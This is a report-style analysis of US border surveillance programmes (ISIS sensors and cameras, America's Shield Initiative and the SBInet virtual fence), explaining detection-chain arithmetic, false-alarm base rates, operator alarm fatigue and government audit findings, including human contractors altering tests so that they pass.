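# Lessons from failed and contested border surveillance systems for autonomous security AI

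## How border sensing works and how it is scored

Border surveillance systems are networks of sensors, cameras, radar, aircraft and software that governments use to try to find people, vehicles and goods crossing a border outside official crossing points. The US Border Patrol began using seismic and magnetic ground sensors in the early 1970s and added low-light television cameras about ten years later. Governments have since bought camera towers, radiation detectors, drones and, most recently, autonomous surveillance towers. These towers use radar, cameras and AI to find, classify and track people, vehicles and animals, and they alert agents without anyone watching the feed. South Korea and Israel have installed similar systems along the border with North Korea and the barrier around Gaza, respectively.

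The agencies that run these systems have had trouble showing how well they work. In 2005 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the department's independent auditor, asked the Border Patrol for figures to support its belief that sensors and cameras multiplied the strength of its force. The Border Patrol had none, as the DHS Office of Inspector General reported that December in *A Review of Remote Surveillance Technology Along U.S. Land Borders* (2005). Agencies have this trouble partly because they keep poor records and partly because of the arithmetic of searching for rare events, which applies to both AI towers and ground sensors.

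### One crossing, link by link

A detection chain links a movement near the border to an outcome. Its steps are sensing, alert, identification, dispatch, interception and a recorded result. These steps are easy to see in the Integrated Surveillance Intelligence System (ISIS), the American system of the mid-2000s, because people did most of the work of connecting them by hand. Suppose one person walks north at night past a buried seismic sensor.

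The sensor transmits only when footsteps cause enough vibration to trigger it. Staff can lower its sensitivity to reduce false alerts, but it may then miss light footsteps. The person may also pass out of range, or the sensor may not be working. The DHS Office of Inspector General described insects shorting out components, moisture corroding them and vehicles crushing them. The sensors had no battery gauge, so a missing test signal was usually the only sign of a flat battery. Crews replaced the batteries about every six months.

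A working sensor then sends an alert by radio to a communications centre, where a database opens a record called a ticket. In much of the terrain, the signal can reach the centre only through a relay tower.

At the centre, a dispatcher tries to identify the cause by steering a camera towards the sensor, if one is close enough. The ISIS cameras could not detect movement themselves, so a person who tripped no sensor went unnoticed unless somebody was watching the right screen. Power cuts disabled cameras, and extreme heat or cold could stop them from responding to commands. If the camera shows nothing, the cause of the vibration remains unknown until an agent goes to look.

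Dispatch depends on a free radio channel and a free agent. Vehicle stops, arrests in progress and threats to officers' safety take priority on the radio. By the time an agent arrives, the walker may have moved on, hidden or turned back across the border.

Finally, the agent reports the cause and the dispatcher types it into the ticket. After a long delay, the dispatcher may close the ticket as "Unidentified", "Not Available" or "Unknown". A failure at this step lets nobody through, but managers and auditors later learn almost everything they know about the system from these tickets.

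The chain from sensing to interception has five links and works only when all of them do. If each link works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of the time. In practice, failures often happen together. A storm can set off many sensors, blind the cameras and slow the agents' vehicles in the same hour. If each link still works 90 per cent of the time overall, this clustering raises the chain's average success rate above 59 per cent, but on the worst nights hardly any link works.

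An autonomous tower combines sensing, alerting and identification in one machine, and people still do the rest of the work. A vendor's figure for how well the tower detects a person on foot therefore covers only the tower's part of the process.

### Measures and tests

Probability of detection is the share of real targets passing through a sensor's area that the sensor reports. A false alarm is an alert caused by anything else, such as an animal, weather, lawful traffic or a fault. Some security engineers keep "false alarm" for faults and call alerts from animals and weather "nuisance alarms". That distinction helps whoever repairs the sensor, but a border agent drives out to check both kinds, so "false alarm" covers both here.

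"False alarm rate" can mean either the share of harmless events that set off an alert or the share of alerts that turn out to be harmless. A sensor can score 5 per cent on the first measure and 85 per cent on the second on the same day, so a brochure and an audit can give correct figures that seem to conflict. In this report, the false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that set off an alert. Precision is the share of alerts that are real targets, and the base rate is the share of all sensed events that are real targets.

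Operational availability is the share of time a system is working and usable. The share of equipment working at a given moment is a rough substitute. The Border Patrol reported about 11,200 ground sensors deployed in August 2005 and about 10,500 operational that October, or roughly 94 per cent, according to *Border Security* (2006), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. If a type of sensor detects 90 per cent of walkers when it works, and 94 per cent of the sensors are working, it detects just under 85 per cent of walkers overall.

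Operational effectiveness is how far a system achieves the mission it was bought for when its ordinary operators use it in real conditions. Different kinds of test bear on it to very different degrees:

- In developmental testing, usually in a laboratory or another controlled setting, contractors check that the design meets the technical requirements of the contract.
- An acceptance test is the check after which the buyer agrees that a delivered system meets the contract. If the contract asks only that a tower detect a walking adult at a stated range, then a cooperative walker on a clear day may be enough to pass it.
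- An operational test is a field trial in realistic conditions, against realistic threats, with the people who will actually use the system. DHS requires that whoever runs it be independent of the developer.

A programme enters its operational test with a few key performance parameters, and failing one can stop the purchase. *Test and Evaluation*, a directive of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the DHS agency that screens air passengers, defines them as capabilities "considered essential" to achieving the objective. Each has a minimum value, called the threshold.

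Under the DHS rating scale described in a 2019 GAO audit of the department's testing, a system that misses one or more thresholds can still be rated "effective with limitations" if it shows some added usefulness in the field. GAO counted that rating as favourable. As worded, the scale applies "not effective" when a system misses every relevant threshold. Readers who learn that a border system passed its operational test therefore still need to know which thresholds it met.

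### Why most alerts are false

On a hypothetical stretch of border, 10 of every 1,000 daily movements are illegal crossings, and the other 990 are cattle, ranch vehicles, hikers, agents and wind-blown brush. If the sensors detect 90 per cent of the crossings and raise an alert for 5 per cent of everything else, they produce 9 true alerts and 49.5 false ones a day, so only about 15 per cent of alerts are real.

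Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general form. With D for the probability of detection, F for the false alarm rate and b for the base rate:

precision = (D × b) ÷ (D × b + F × (1 − b))

With D at 0.9, F at 0.05 and b at 0.01, this is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495), or 15.4 per cent.

Agents spend N × (1 − b) × F × t on false alerts each day, where N is the number of movements a day and t is the time one agent spends on each false alert. That time varies greatly with terrain and distance. At an assumed 45 minutes each, the 49.5 false alerts take about 37 agent-hours a day, or nearly five eight-hour shifts.

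Now let crossings fall tenfold, to one a day, while the cattle and the ranch vehicles carry on as before.

| | 10 illegal crossings a day | 1 illegal crossing a day |
|---|---|---|
| Other movements | 990 | 990 |
| True alerts | 9 | 0.9 |
| False alerts | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Precision | 15.4% | 1.8% |
| Agent-hours spent on false alerts | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Agent-hours on false alerts for each true one | 4.1 | 41.3 |

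If crossings fall tenfold and the sensors perform just as before, agents do ten times as much wasted work for each real detection. Steep falls do happen, though they are not always tenfold. US border agencies recorded over 2.9 million encounters with noncitizens in fiscal year 2024 and about 692,000 in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026). Those totals include people who presented themselves at official crossing points, so they are not a base rate for any sensor, but they show how quickly the number of people arriving can change. Precision measured in a busy year is therefore a poor guide to precision in a quiet one, and a system that agents found useful in the busy year may become a burden without developing any fault.

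In the original example, raising the detection rate D from 90 to 100 per cent lifts precision only from 15.4 to 16.8 per cent, while cutting the false alarm rate F from 5 to 0.5 per cent lifts it to about 65 per cent. The strongest case for AI on a border tower is therefore its ability to dismiss harmless movement, such as a cow, and the false alarm rate deserves at least as much attention in a trial as the detection rate.

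Computer security met the same problem earlier. In 2000 Stefan Axelsson argued that software for spotting network intrusions needs a very low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), the field still had no clear understanding of how low that rate must be. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites Yang and colleagues' measurements at a working security centre, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. True attacks made up 0.01 per cent of them, or between two and thirteen a day. Another 49 per cent were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business reason. The border equivalent is a sensor correctly detecting a rancher's truck.

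Average workload also leaves out the time alerts spend waiting. Suppose that alerts in the original example arrive at random around the clock and that the time each takes varies randomly around 45 minutes. The 58.5 alerts a day, true and false, make up about 44 hours of work. With three agents always on duty, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 14 minutes for a free agent. Two agents have 48 hours between them, enough to cover the work, but the average wait is nearly four hours, by which time the walker is long gone. In *The impact of false and nuisance alarms on the design optimization*, Bandlow, Jones and colleagues modelled this kind of effect in the protection of guarded sites and found that even low rates of false and nuisance alarms can slow detection and response. They concluded that analyses that leave out the operator give optimistic estimates.

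### Operators who stop believing

False alarms waste time and change how people treat later alerts. Designers of safety systems usually set alarm thresholds low because a missed event seems worse than a needless check. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how this makes most alarms false, so operators trust them less and respond more slowly or stop responding. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

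In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 university students demanding tasks and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. They also varied how urgent the alarms seemed. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so when a quarter of the alarms were real, they answered roughly a quarter. The other 10 per cent or so answered either all of the alarms or none. Urgency and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

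If agents in the worked example behaved this way, answering 15 per cent of alerts without knowing which were real, they would reach about 1.4 of the 9 true ones. A sensor with a 90 per cent probability of detection would then lead to a response for 14 per cent of crossings. This estimate goes beyond what the study tested, which did not include alarms with reliability as low as 15 per cent, and the students at a console had little to lose from missing an alarm. Agents also usually know details such as the hour, the place and whether neighbouring sensors fired in sequence, and can use them to choose better than chance.

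Later findings are mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, a study of warning sounds in driving scenes, also states that many false alarms reduce compliance. But its participants ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low, and some earlier driving studies found similar compliance across different false alarm rates. The general tendency looks sound, but laboratory results are not a reliable basis for predicting a precise response rate for border agents.

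Operators who are ordered to check every alert may still miss real targets. *Human Factors in Security*, a 2018 paper by Speed, Woo and colleagues from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, describes an experiment in which student interns looked for a perfect letter T among Ls and misshapen Ts in 1,000 successive images. In one condition, only the last image contained a target. By the time it appeared, the 13 people in that condition had been looking for over two hours, and only one of them found it. The other 12 looked at the image but did not see the target, an error that researchers call the prevalence effect.

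The group was small, the results were preliminary, and searching for letters is very different from monitoring a perimeter. *Characterizing Human Performance* (Speed, Wheeler and colleagues, 2021) used a more realistic task, with simulated video of intruders at an alarmed fence. Its 12 subjects spotted the intruders too easily for a useful comparison of detection rates, but they still became more biased towards answering "no threat" as intruders became rarer. Together with older research on rare targets, the Sandia work suggests that a camera check by a tired operator is a weaker safeguard than it appears on a diagram of the detection chain. Managers must also choose between leaving some alerts unchecked and having operators check so many that they stop noticing what is on the screen.

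### The missing denominator

Auditors can calculate precision because every alert leaves a ticket, but only for alerts whose cause an agent established. In 2005, the inspector general found that 90 per cent or more of sensor alerts of known cause were false. Calculating the probability of detection requires the number of people who actually crossed, including those who crossed unseen and do not appear in any sensor log.

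Arrest totals are not a reliable measure of how well sensors work. Arrests may rise because more people came or because the sensors improved, and they may fall because the sensors failed or because they worked so well that people stayed away. Border Patrol officials made that last point to the DHS Office of Inspector General when they warned against judging cameras by arrests.

US law distinguishes several groups of people who cross the border. Got-aways are people whom agents see entering unlawfully, or detect from traces such as footprints, but do not catch. Turn backs are people who enter and promptly return in response to enforcement. Others cross undetected. DHS publishes an observational apprehension rate, which GAO explains is apprehensions divided by apprehensions plus got-aways. The rate therefore excludes people who cross undetected.

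That omission means the rate can improve when surveillance gets worse. If 100 people cross and agents catch 60, see another 20 escape and miss 20 entirely, the observational rate is 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent, although agents caught only 60 per cent of those who crossed. Suppose better sensors reveal 10 of the unseen 20, but there are too few agents to catch them. Arrests stay at 60 and the rate drops to 67 per cent. If sensors are switched off instead, so that 10 of the original 20 got-aways go unrecorded, the rate rises to 86 per cent with the same 60 arrests.

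DHS has to estimate how many people cross undetected. The model it has used since 2016 starts from people whom agents have already caught and assumes that those who mean to evade detection keep trying until they get in. In a simplified example, suppose agents catch and return 1,000 people, 800 try again, and agents catch 400 of those. The chance of being caught is then about one half, and the number who got through can be calculated from that. The result depends heavily on how many people try again. If only 500 did, the same 400 arrests would imply an 80 per cent chance of being caught. DHS took its information on who intended to try again from a survey by a Mexican research institute, El Colegio de la Frontera Norte, which did not run in 2021 or 2022. GAO noted in 2021 that the model also assumed agents catch every family that crosses unlawfully.

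DHS statisticians told GAO that migration patterns had changed and that the model no longer reflected current conditions. They have considered replacing it with a simulator that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the DHS agency that includes the Border Patrol, has been developing since 2017. The simulator combines data on the location and capabilities of sensors with assumptions about how migrants and agents react to one another. The statisticians thought that its estimate of got-aways was too high. GAO's more basic objection was that nobody can fully validate either model against observed data, because undetected entry is "an unobservable quantity". The simulator's estimates also cannot serve as evidence of the sensors' capabilities, because the simulator takes those capabilities as an input.

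An agency can use controlled crossings to measure how many people its sensors detect. It sends a known number of its own people across a monitored stretch and compares that number with the alerts. This gives a detection rate for one place, season and style of walking, if there are enough trials and the operators do not know about them in advance. At official crossing points, CBP has a programme for measuring how well its inspections work, but the programme's sample is too small to estimate how many people enter unlawfully there. Officials told GAO that the programme would not run in fiscal year 2026.

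### Who audits the US systems

The DHS inspector general audits the department internally, and GAO audits it on behalf of Congress. Both rely heavily on the agencies' own records, so whatever a dispatcher left out of a ticket is usually missing from the audit too. The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2017 requires DHS to report 43 border security metrics every year and GAO to review them every two years for a decade. In June 2026 GAO found that the latest report covered 40 of the 43, that 19 of these departed from their legal definitions, and that the data stopped at fiscal year 2022. DHS had carried out two of the eight recommendations GAO had made since 2019. DHS's Office of Test and Evaluation approves test plans and the choice of operational tester, and rates the results before major purchasing decisions. Between August 2010 and December 2018 it issued 49 such ratings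 across DHS, 20 of them unfavourable, according to GAO's 2019 audit. Programmes usually went ahead, often with conditions. The office's staff told GAO that they had to concentrate on programmes already in testing and could not help those at an early stage, when a buyer is still deciding what a system must do and how to check it.

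## Ground sensors and remote cameras: the 2005 audit

By the summer of 2005 the Integrated Surveillance Intelligence System (ISIS) had 255 working camera sites in addition to its ground sensors. GAO reported that the government budgeted $452.4 million for ISIS and its planned successor between 1997 and 2005 and spent $340.3 million of it. Officials told GAO that the equipment covered about 4 per cent of the land borders with Canada and Mexico. That year the DHS Office of Inspector General collected five days of alert tickets from six stretches of border and counted the outcomes. The press soon quoted the resulting percentages, sometimes as shares of the wrong total.

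### Sensors and cameras joined by hand

In February 1999 the head of the Immigration and Naturalization Service, which then ran the Border Patrol, told Congress that a triggered sensor would automatically turn a designated camera towards it. This worked only in tests, and not well. The signal passed from sensor to camera, but the camera did not consistently point at the right place, and the software failed when several sensors near one camera fired in quick succession. A walking group triggers sensors this way because agents bury them in strings, to judge a group's direction, speed and size from the order and timing of the alerts.

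Neither the camera contract nor the software contract required the automatic link between sensors and cameras, and a senior official told the DHS Office of Inspector General that it had not been affordable at the time. Dispatchers therefore had to link alerts to cameras manually. At one site a single dispatcher handled the radio, the sensor alerts and 32 cameras, using three keyboards to steer the cameras. Between September 2001 and March 2005 the Border Patrol gained 1,255 agents and lost three dispatchers. One senior official said he needed no more agents until he had more dispatchers to support them.

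### Paying for the cameras

A ground sensor cost about $3,500. A camera site needed a pole 60 to 80 feet high, power, a radio link, a lease and an environmental assessment, and took 20 months on average to complete. In hearings printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Mismanagement of the Border Surveillance System* (2007), a subcommittee chairman put the cost at about $800,000 a site, and the DHS inspector general agreed. The figure is rough. It appears to be the main camera contract, about $200 million, divided by 255 sites, although earlier orders had paid for 105 of them. The contractor's own figures, more than $150 million and 246 sites, give at least $610,000 a site.

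The Border Patrol bought the cameras through the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other federal agencies. In 1999 GSA gave a small firm, International Microwave Corporation, a $2 million order, and a year later it gave the firm an agreement worth more than $257 million without a new competition. GSA's deputy inspector general, Joel Gallay, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the firm's underlying contract was for radios and microwave equipment and did not cover the construction the towers required. GSA reached the same conclusion in October 2003 and told the firm to stop billing for construction, which in effect stopped new building. In August 2005, 168 camera sites were still unfinished.

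The Border Patrol was supposed to certify each invoice before GSA paid it. In the six installation orders that the DHS Office of Inspector General checked, GSA paid 65 invoices, and the Border Patrol could show that it had approved seven. The contract also required the firm to test its own installations, so where nobody certified the invoice, the only check on a new site may have been a test by the firm seeking payment for it. GSA's auditors looked at eight sites in 2004 and found none fully operational, although the firm had received nearly $20 million for them.

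L-3 Communications, which had bought the firm in 2002, disputed much of this before the House Committee on Homeland Security. Joseph Saponaro, president of the L-3 division concerned, said that four of the eight sites were effectively complete when the contract ended in September 2004. He blamed the incomplete work at the other four on the government's difficulties with land rights and environmental assessments, and complained that the auditors had published without asking L-3 to comment. DHS wrote to GAO that the Border Patrol had been questioning invoices since 2001 and that GSA often paid them without replying. By February 2006 neither agency denied making mistakes. Gregory Giddens, who ran the successor programme at DHS, said the government had structured the purchase as if it were buying a commodity.

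### What the inspectors counted

The DHS Office of Inspector General collected every ticket opened during five 24-hour periods in April and May 2005 in six Border Patrol sectors (regional commands). Three were on the Mexican border (El Paso, Laredo and Tucson) and three on the Canadian border (Blaine, Grand Forks and Swanton). Sensors had generated 31,787 of the 32,741 tickets.

The inspectors used "false alarm" broadly, to include alerts caused by local traffic, people leaving the country, trains and animals as well as by faults, repair work and weather. Among southwestern alerts of known cause, faults, repairs and weather accounted for only 2 per cent. Another 90 per cent had other harmless causes, mostly real movement past a sensor. More reliable sensors would therefore have prevented very few false alarms, because the sensors' main weakness was that they could not distinguish a rancher's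 truck from a smuggler's.

The press reported that 62 per cent of alerts were never resolved, that about 90 per cent of those investigated had an innocent cause, and that 252 led to arrests. All three figures are in the audit, but they cover only the three southwestern sectors and are not measured against the same total.

| Outcome, per 100 sensor alerts | Southwest, all 29,710 alerts | Southwest, alerts of known cause only | North, all 2,077 alerts |
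|---|---|---|---|
| Cause never established | 62 | – | 7 |
| False alarm | 34 | 92 | 92 |
| Crossers identified but not arrested | 3 | 6 | under 1 |
| Arrest | under 1 | 2 | under 1 |

The audit's percentages are rounded, so the first two columns do not convert into each other exactly. The southwestern false alarm rate is 34 per cent if unresolved alerts are included in the denominator and 92 per cent if they are excluded. The northern rate hardly changes, because agents there established the cause of 93 per cent of alerts.

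Because 62 per cent of alerts were unresolved, the precision of the southwestern sensors could be anywhere from about 4 per cent, if none of those alerts was a real crossing, to about 66 per cent, if all of them were. Neither extreme is plausible. Judging by the alerts whose cause was known, the inspectors thought that only a small percentage of the unresolved ones could have been illegal crossers. But even if only 8 per cent of the roughly 18,400 unresolved alerts were real, that would be nearly 1,500 in five days, compared with 252 that ended in arrest. One group can set off several sensors, so this is not a count of people or groups.

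The assumption is also doubtful. The inspectors attributed the unresolved alerts to busy dispatchers, a shortage of free agents and late arrivals. Dispatchers and agents are busiest when many people are crossing, and a late agent is more likely to miss a person who keeps walking than a herd of cattle. These factors would make real crossings more common among the unresolved alerts than among the rest. On the other hand, busy dispatchers may have chosen not to pursue the least suspicious alerts, which would make real crossings less common among the unresolved ones.

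The sectors also recorded results differently. One southwestern sector closed 10,252 sensor tickets as "Unidentified" and three as "Not Available". Another closed 7,503 as "Not Available" and none as "Unidentified". Those two sectors account for about 17,750 of the roughly 18,400 unresolved alerts, so the third must have resolved nearly all of its own. The mix of known causes may therefore describe the third sector better than the other two. The Border Patrol uses "Not Available" when an agent has investigated but has no result yet, and "Unidentified" when no agent has reported a result. The 62 per cent of alerts that were never resolved therefore include some that agents did investigate.

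The volume of alerts explains much of this. The southwestern sensors produced an alert every 44 seconds in each sector, or nearly 2,000 a day. If each alert took 45 minutes to check, as in the earlier worked example, a sector would need about 186 eight-hour shifts a day to check them all. Agents can clear neighbouring alerts in one trip, so the real workload would have been lower, but the inspectors still concluded that the staff could not keep up.

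### Were cameras better than sensors?

Nextgov's *IG*, a news report on the audit, stated that cameras had produced 57 per cent of all arrests on the southwestern border and sensors less than 1 per cent. The inspectors had instead measured the share of each source's own tickets that ended in arrest. According to their counts, many more arrests began with sensors than with cameras.

| Source of ticket, southwest | Tickets | Tickets ending in arrest | Arrests per 100 tickets | Share of all arrests |
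|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 29,710 | 252 | 0.8 | 35% |
| Cameras | 155 | 89 | 57 | 12% |
| Other sources | 780 | 382 | 49 | 53% |

Comparing sensors and cameras per ticket is unfair to sensors, as the DHS Office of Inspector General acknowledged in a footnote. Sensor tickets open automatically, but a camera ticket exists only because a dispatcher saw something suspicious on the screen and entered it, so a person had already filtered out the cattle and ranch trucks. The tickets also did not record when a dispatcher had used both. If a sensor alert led a dispatcher to turn a camera and spot a group, there is no way to tell how much each contributed to the arrest.

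A fairer comparison counts only the tickets in which agents established that somebody was crossing or about to cross. About 58 per cent of those from cameras ended in arrests, compared with about a quarter of those from sensors. Cameras may have a real advantage, since an operator can keep watching a group and guide agents towards it. But the sensor figure may be too low, because a group that walks past four sensors can generate four tickets, and the audit does not show how dispatchers closed the other three after an arrest.

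The inspectors also concluded that other sources, chiefly sightings by agents, other agencies and the public, were about as effective per ticket as cameras. An agent who sees someone crossing is usually close enough to make the arrest, which raises the rate for these sources. The rate also depends on what each sector chose to log. One southwestern sector recorded 244 vehicle stops, nearly a third of all the tickets in this group, and another recorded none. In the north, the inspectors judged these sources better than cameras, but they had produced two arrests from 13 tickets and cameras none from six, which is too little evidence to support a ranking.

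The inspector general also muddled the sensor figures in his testimony to Congress. Skinner (2005), in *Statement of Richard L. Skinner*, said that 2 per cent of southwestern sensor alerts had led to arrests, but that was the rate for alerts of known cause. The rate for all alerts was under 1 per cent. Biesecker repeated the claim in the trade press, in *Current Border Surveillance System Shows Little Success, DHS IG Says*. The mistake made the sensors look better than the audit had found them. Quoting the 90 per cent false alarm figure without its denominator also obscured how little anyone knew about most alerts.

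### The agency's reply

CBP accepted all seven of the inspectors' recommendations but rejected much of the report. Its acting commissioner, Deborah Spero, wrote on 5 December 2005 that the agency did not agree with the report's "content, tone and balance", according to Nextgov. She said that it contained inaccurate information and left out significant facts, and that many of the problems dated from before April 2001, when the Border Patrol took over the programme. Her point about timing is fair for the original camera contract, but it does not apply to the alerts sampled in 2005.

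Skinner judged five of the seven responses insufficient. When asked to develop measures of whether the technology made agents more effective, CBP said it was already applying them, using the alert tickets and a separate enforcement database. The inspectors replied that nobody had mentioned using the database this way during their fieldwork. CBP also said it had defined the ticket fields that describe how agents respond to an alert, but it did not explain how it would standardise the fields that record the results. Every arrest and false alarm figure in the audit comes from those results fields.

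Border Patrol staff in the sectors offered a better defence, telling the DHS Office of Inspector General that they used patterns in the alerts to decide where to station agents and bury more sensors. If an agent then caught someone by waiting in the right place, the ticket would probably list the agent's own observation as the source of the arrest, so arrests per alert would not include this benefit. But the Border Patrol had no figures for the size of the benefit, and none of the sector officials was analysing how accurate the alerts were.

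### America's Shield Initiative

DHS had already begun to plan a replacement, America's Shield Initiative, which it approved in the autumn of 2004 at an estimated cost of $2.5 billion. The new programme absorbed ISIS and was meant to watch the entire land border between official crossing points, day and night and in all weathers. The planning documents listed seven shortfalls of ISIS that it would correct, including thin coverage, costly maintenance, poor mobility and the missing link between sensors and cameras. The list did not include false alarms. GAO found that the planned capabilities matched every listed shortfall except maintenance.

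In June 2005 the DHS board that reviews large investments declined to approve the programme's next stage, and by September the deputy secretary had ordered a re-evaluation. GAO supported that decision in February 2006, mostly because of management problems rather than how well the sensors detected people. The programme had not assessed how it would affect other parts of DHS, such as the office that detains and deports people, which could have more work if agents caught more crossers. It had filled 30 of its 47 posts and defined the duties of three. It had no established process for overseeing contractors, the weakness that had damaged the camera contract, and no project plan for the ISIS equipment it was still installing.

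DHS agreed with GAO, stopped work on the programme and moved some of its staff to a broader effort, the Secure Border Initiative. It told GAO that a technology-driven programme would have been only a partial solution. It planned to ask private companies to propose a complete one, with performance measures to show whether added resources improved results, and hoped to choose a contractor by September 2006.

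## SBInet: the virtual fence cancelled in 2011

In September 2006 CBP hired Boeing to design, build, test and maintain the system that would replace ISIS, under a three-year contract that CBP could extend by up to three more years. The Secure Border Initiative Network, or SBInet, was to be a "virtual fence" of radar and camera towers along the whole border with Mexico, and CBP at first expected to finish it by early 2009. When DHS cancelled the programme in January 2011, it had spent nearly $1 billion and the towers covered 53 miles of the border in Arizona.

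GAO published three audits of SBInet in 2010, all under the main title *Secure Border Initiative*. The January audit covered testing, the May audit covered requirements and costs, and the October audit covered the government's supervision of Boeing.

### One screen for radar, sensors and cameras

Under ISIS, dispatchers matched sensor alerts to cameras by hand, and a person who tripped no sensor usually went unnoticed. SBInet added radar, which can pick up movement across a wide area. Boeing was to buy the radar, cameras and ground sensors ready-made and write software to show their data on one screen, called the common operating picture.

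The radar would detect moving objects and show their positions on the screen. The screen would also show alerts from ground sensors, which detected the heat and vibration of walkers and the metal in vehicles. An operator in a command centre would then point a camera at the spot and decide whether the object was a person, a vehicle or an animal. The screen would also show the nearest agents' locations so the operator could choose whom to send. Agents would see the same picture on terminals in their vehicles.

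Block 1, the version that reached the border, did not send the picture to agents' vehicles, show agents' positions, or take in data from the Border Patrol's older camera towers and truck-mounted radars. GAO told Congress in March 2011 that some of the original ideas had proved too difficult or costly and that agents had said they did not need others. Boeing had therefore connected sensing and identification, but an operator still had to tell agents where to go.

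### Project 28

Boeing's first stretch of the virtual fence, called Project 28, covered 28 miles of the Border Patrol's Tucson sector in Arizona. CBP ordered it in October 2006 for a fixed price of $20.7 million, so Boeing had to cover any overruns. Boeing finished eight months late because it had trouble getting the cameras and radars to work with the display software. GAO traced the trouble partly to poorly developed requirements and weak supervision of the contractor.

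DHS accepted the system in February 2008 and paid the full price, although GAO told Congress that month that the system did not fully meet expectations. CBP also paid Boeing $10.6 million to maintain it for two years, under a contract that reimbursed Boeing's costs and added a fee. The fixed price protected the government from an overrun during construction, but not from DHS's willingness to accept a system that fell short.

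By September 2008, DHS and Boeing were describing Project 28 to Congress as a prototype, in which faults were to be expected (The Washington Times, 2011). That was reasonable for a first attempt, provided that CBP learned from it. Programme officials said they had learned to involve Border Patrol agents earlier. Richard Stana, who directed GAO's work on homeland security, told The Washington Times that agents had received laptops that did not work. They would have preferred a cheaper alternative that included a laser pointer to lead them to people crossing.

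### Tests that Boeing wrote and ran

CBP planned to install Block 1 first in the areas of the Tucson and Ajo Border Patrol stations, both in the Tucson sector. Boeing would test the individual components, then the assembled system, and then the installed towers. Border Patrol agents would try the system before installation and run an operational test afterwards. GAO approved of this order but found serious faults in how CBP and Boeing carried out the early stages.

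Boeing wrote the test plans, ran the tests, and supplied the test director and quality assurance staff. CBP's programme office reviewed the documents and sent witnesses. Contractors commonly run developmental tests, but the buyer must then check the plans carefully, and the programme office had neither detailed criteria for judging them nor enough time. In one case the government waived its review period, so nobody in the office reviewed the plan before the test. Officials also skipped some of the rehearsals that would have exposed mistakes in the test instructions.

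None of the ten test plans GAO examined adequately described what could go wrong with the testing. Eight had no procedure for changing the instructions during a test. The plan for the network and security centre matched 28 of its 100 requirements to the wrong tests. Boeing also tested that component on a laboratory network that did not resemble the one in the field.

The instructions for individual tests, known as test cases, had similar gaps. GAO checked a random sample of 60 of the 251 component test cases and estimated that 97 per cent listed the steps, but only 37 per cent fully described the test conditions and 32 per cent gave the necessary inputs. Without that information, testers cannot reliably repeat a test or work out why something failed.

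The testers departed from the written procedures in 211 of 299 component tests and all 12 system tests, or 72 per cent of the total. The changes ranged from trivial corrections, such as changing the colour of an indicator light or adding an instruction to click "OK", to complete rewrites of the procedures. In one case the testers crossed out a step confirming that the system had received detections from certain sensors, and wrote that they had not tested those sensors. GAO did not say how many of the changes were serious, so the 72 per cent is better evidence of poor preparation than of rigged tests.

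The evidence that testers changed tests in order to pass is narrower, and it came from people working for CBP. In April 2009 the programme office wrote to Boeing that changes to the system tests appeared "designed to pass the test" rather than to show that the system qualified. A contractor that the office had hired for an independent check of the testing reported similar changes in the component tests. One of these tests involved the unit on each tower that gathers sensor data and relays it to the command centre. The testers shortened the radar scan and limited it to a small spot chosen in advance, ignored the rest and recorded a pass.

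A scan like that is much easier for the equipment than a working day on the border, when the radar has to cover its whole area, blowing brush and rain also show up, and nobody knows in advance where the next person will appear. The result showed that the unit worked under easy conditions, but the record listed a pass without mentioning those conditions.

CBP accepted that the changes were excessive but told GAO that those in the system tests were largely procedural and "did not affect the verification activity". That is hard to reconcile with the letter CBP's own programme office had sent Boeing. Government witnesses shared responsibility, because an unwritten agreement let Boeing's testers change a procedure if Boeing's quality assurance officer and the government witness approved first. GAO found that this agreement was generally followed.

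Officials blamed the tight schedule and vague requirements, which led testers to rewrite steps according to their own interpretation. A 2007 DHS review had found 19 of the operational requirements incomplete, unaffordable or impossible to verify, including one for "complete coverage" of the border. The programme office left the 12 that applied to Block 1 essentially unchanged, expecting to sort them out through testing. But testers have to know what a requirement means before they can tell whether the system has met it.

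### Defects found faster than fixed

Between March 2008 and July 2009 the programme recorded 1,333 defects, and testers generally found new ones faster than Boeing fixed them. GAO took this as a sign that the system was not maturing. By July 2009 the backlog should have been shrinking, because testers had been repeating component and system tests for months to check earlier repairs. A growing backlog is less alarming at the start of testing, when each new test reaches parts of the system that nobody has checked.

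The total is also a poor measure of severity, because 801 of the defects, or 60 per cent, had no priority rating. The programme office left the rating to Boeing, which regularly rated only software faults. Managers therefore could not tell how many of the remaining defects would stop the system from working.

Some plainly mattered. In February 2009 the DHS board that reviews large purchases halted the installation of equipment on the Tucson towers because of five faults:

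- The radar's circuit breaker often tripped.
- Operators' workstations often crashed.
- Towers swayed too much in bad weather.
- Bad weather produced false radar detections, known as clutter.
- Camera images were blurred.

In May officials told the board that they had resolved each problem or found a way to work around it, and installation resumed after a delay of about a month. The workaround for the circuit breaker was software that let staff reset it remotely instead of driving to the tower. The underlying fault still occasionally disabled the radar and was still under investigation that October.

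### A shrinking list of requirements

CBP scaled back SBInet while developing it. In September 2008 it planned to install Block 1 in three Border Patrol sectors with 655 miles of border. By December it had dropped the El Paso sector, leaving 387 miles. Between October 2008 and September 2009, the number of detailed component requirements for the first two sites fell from 1,286 to 880, according to GAO.

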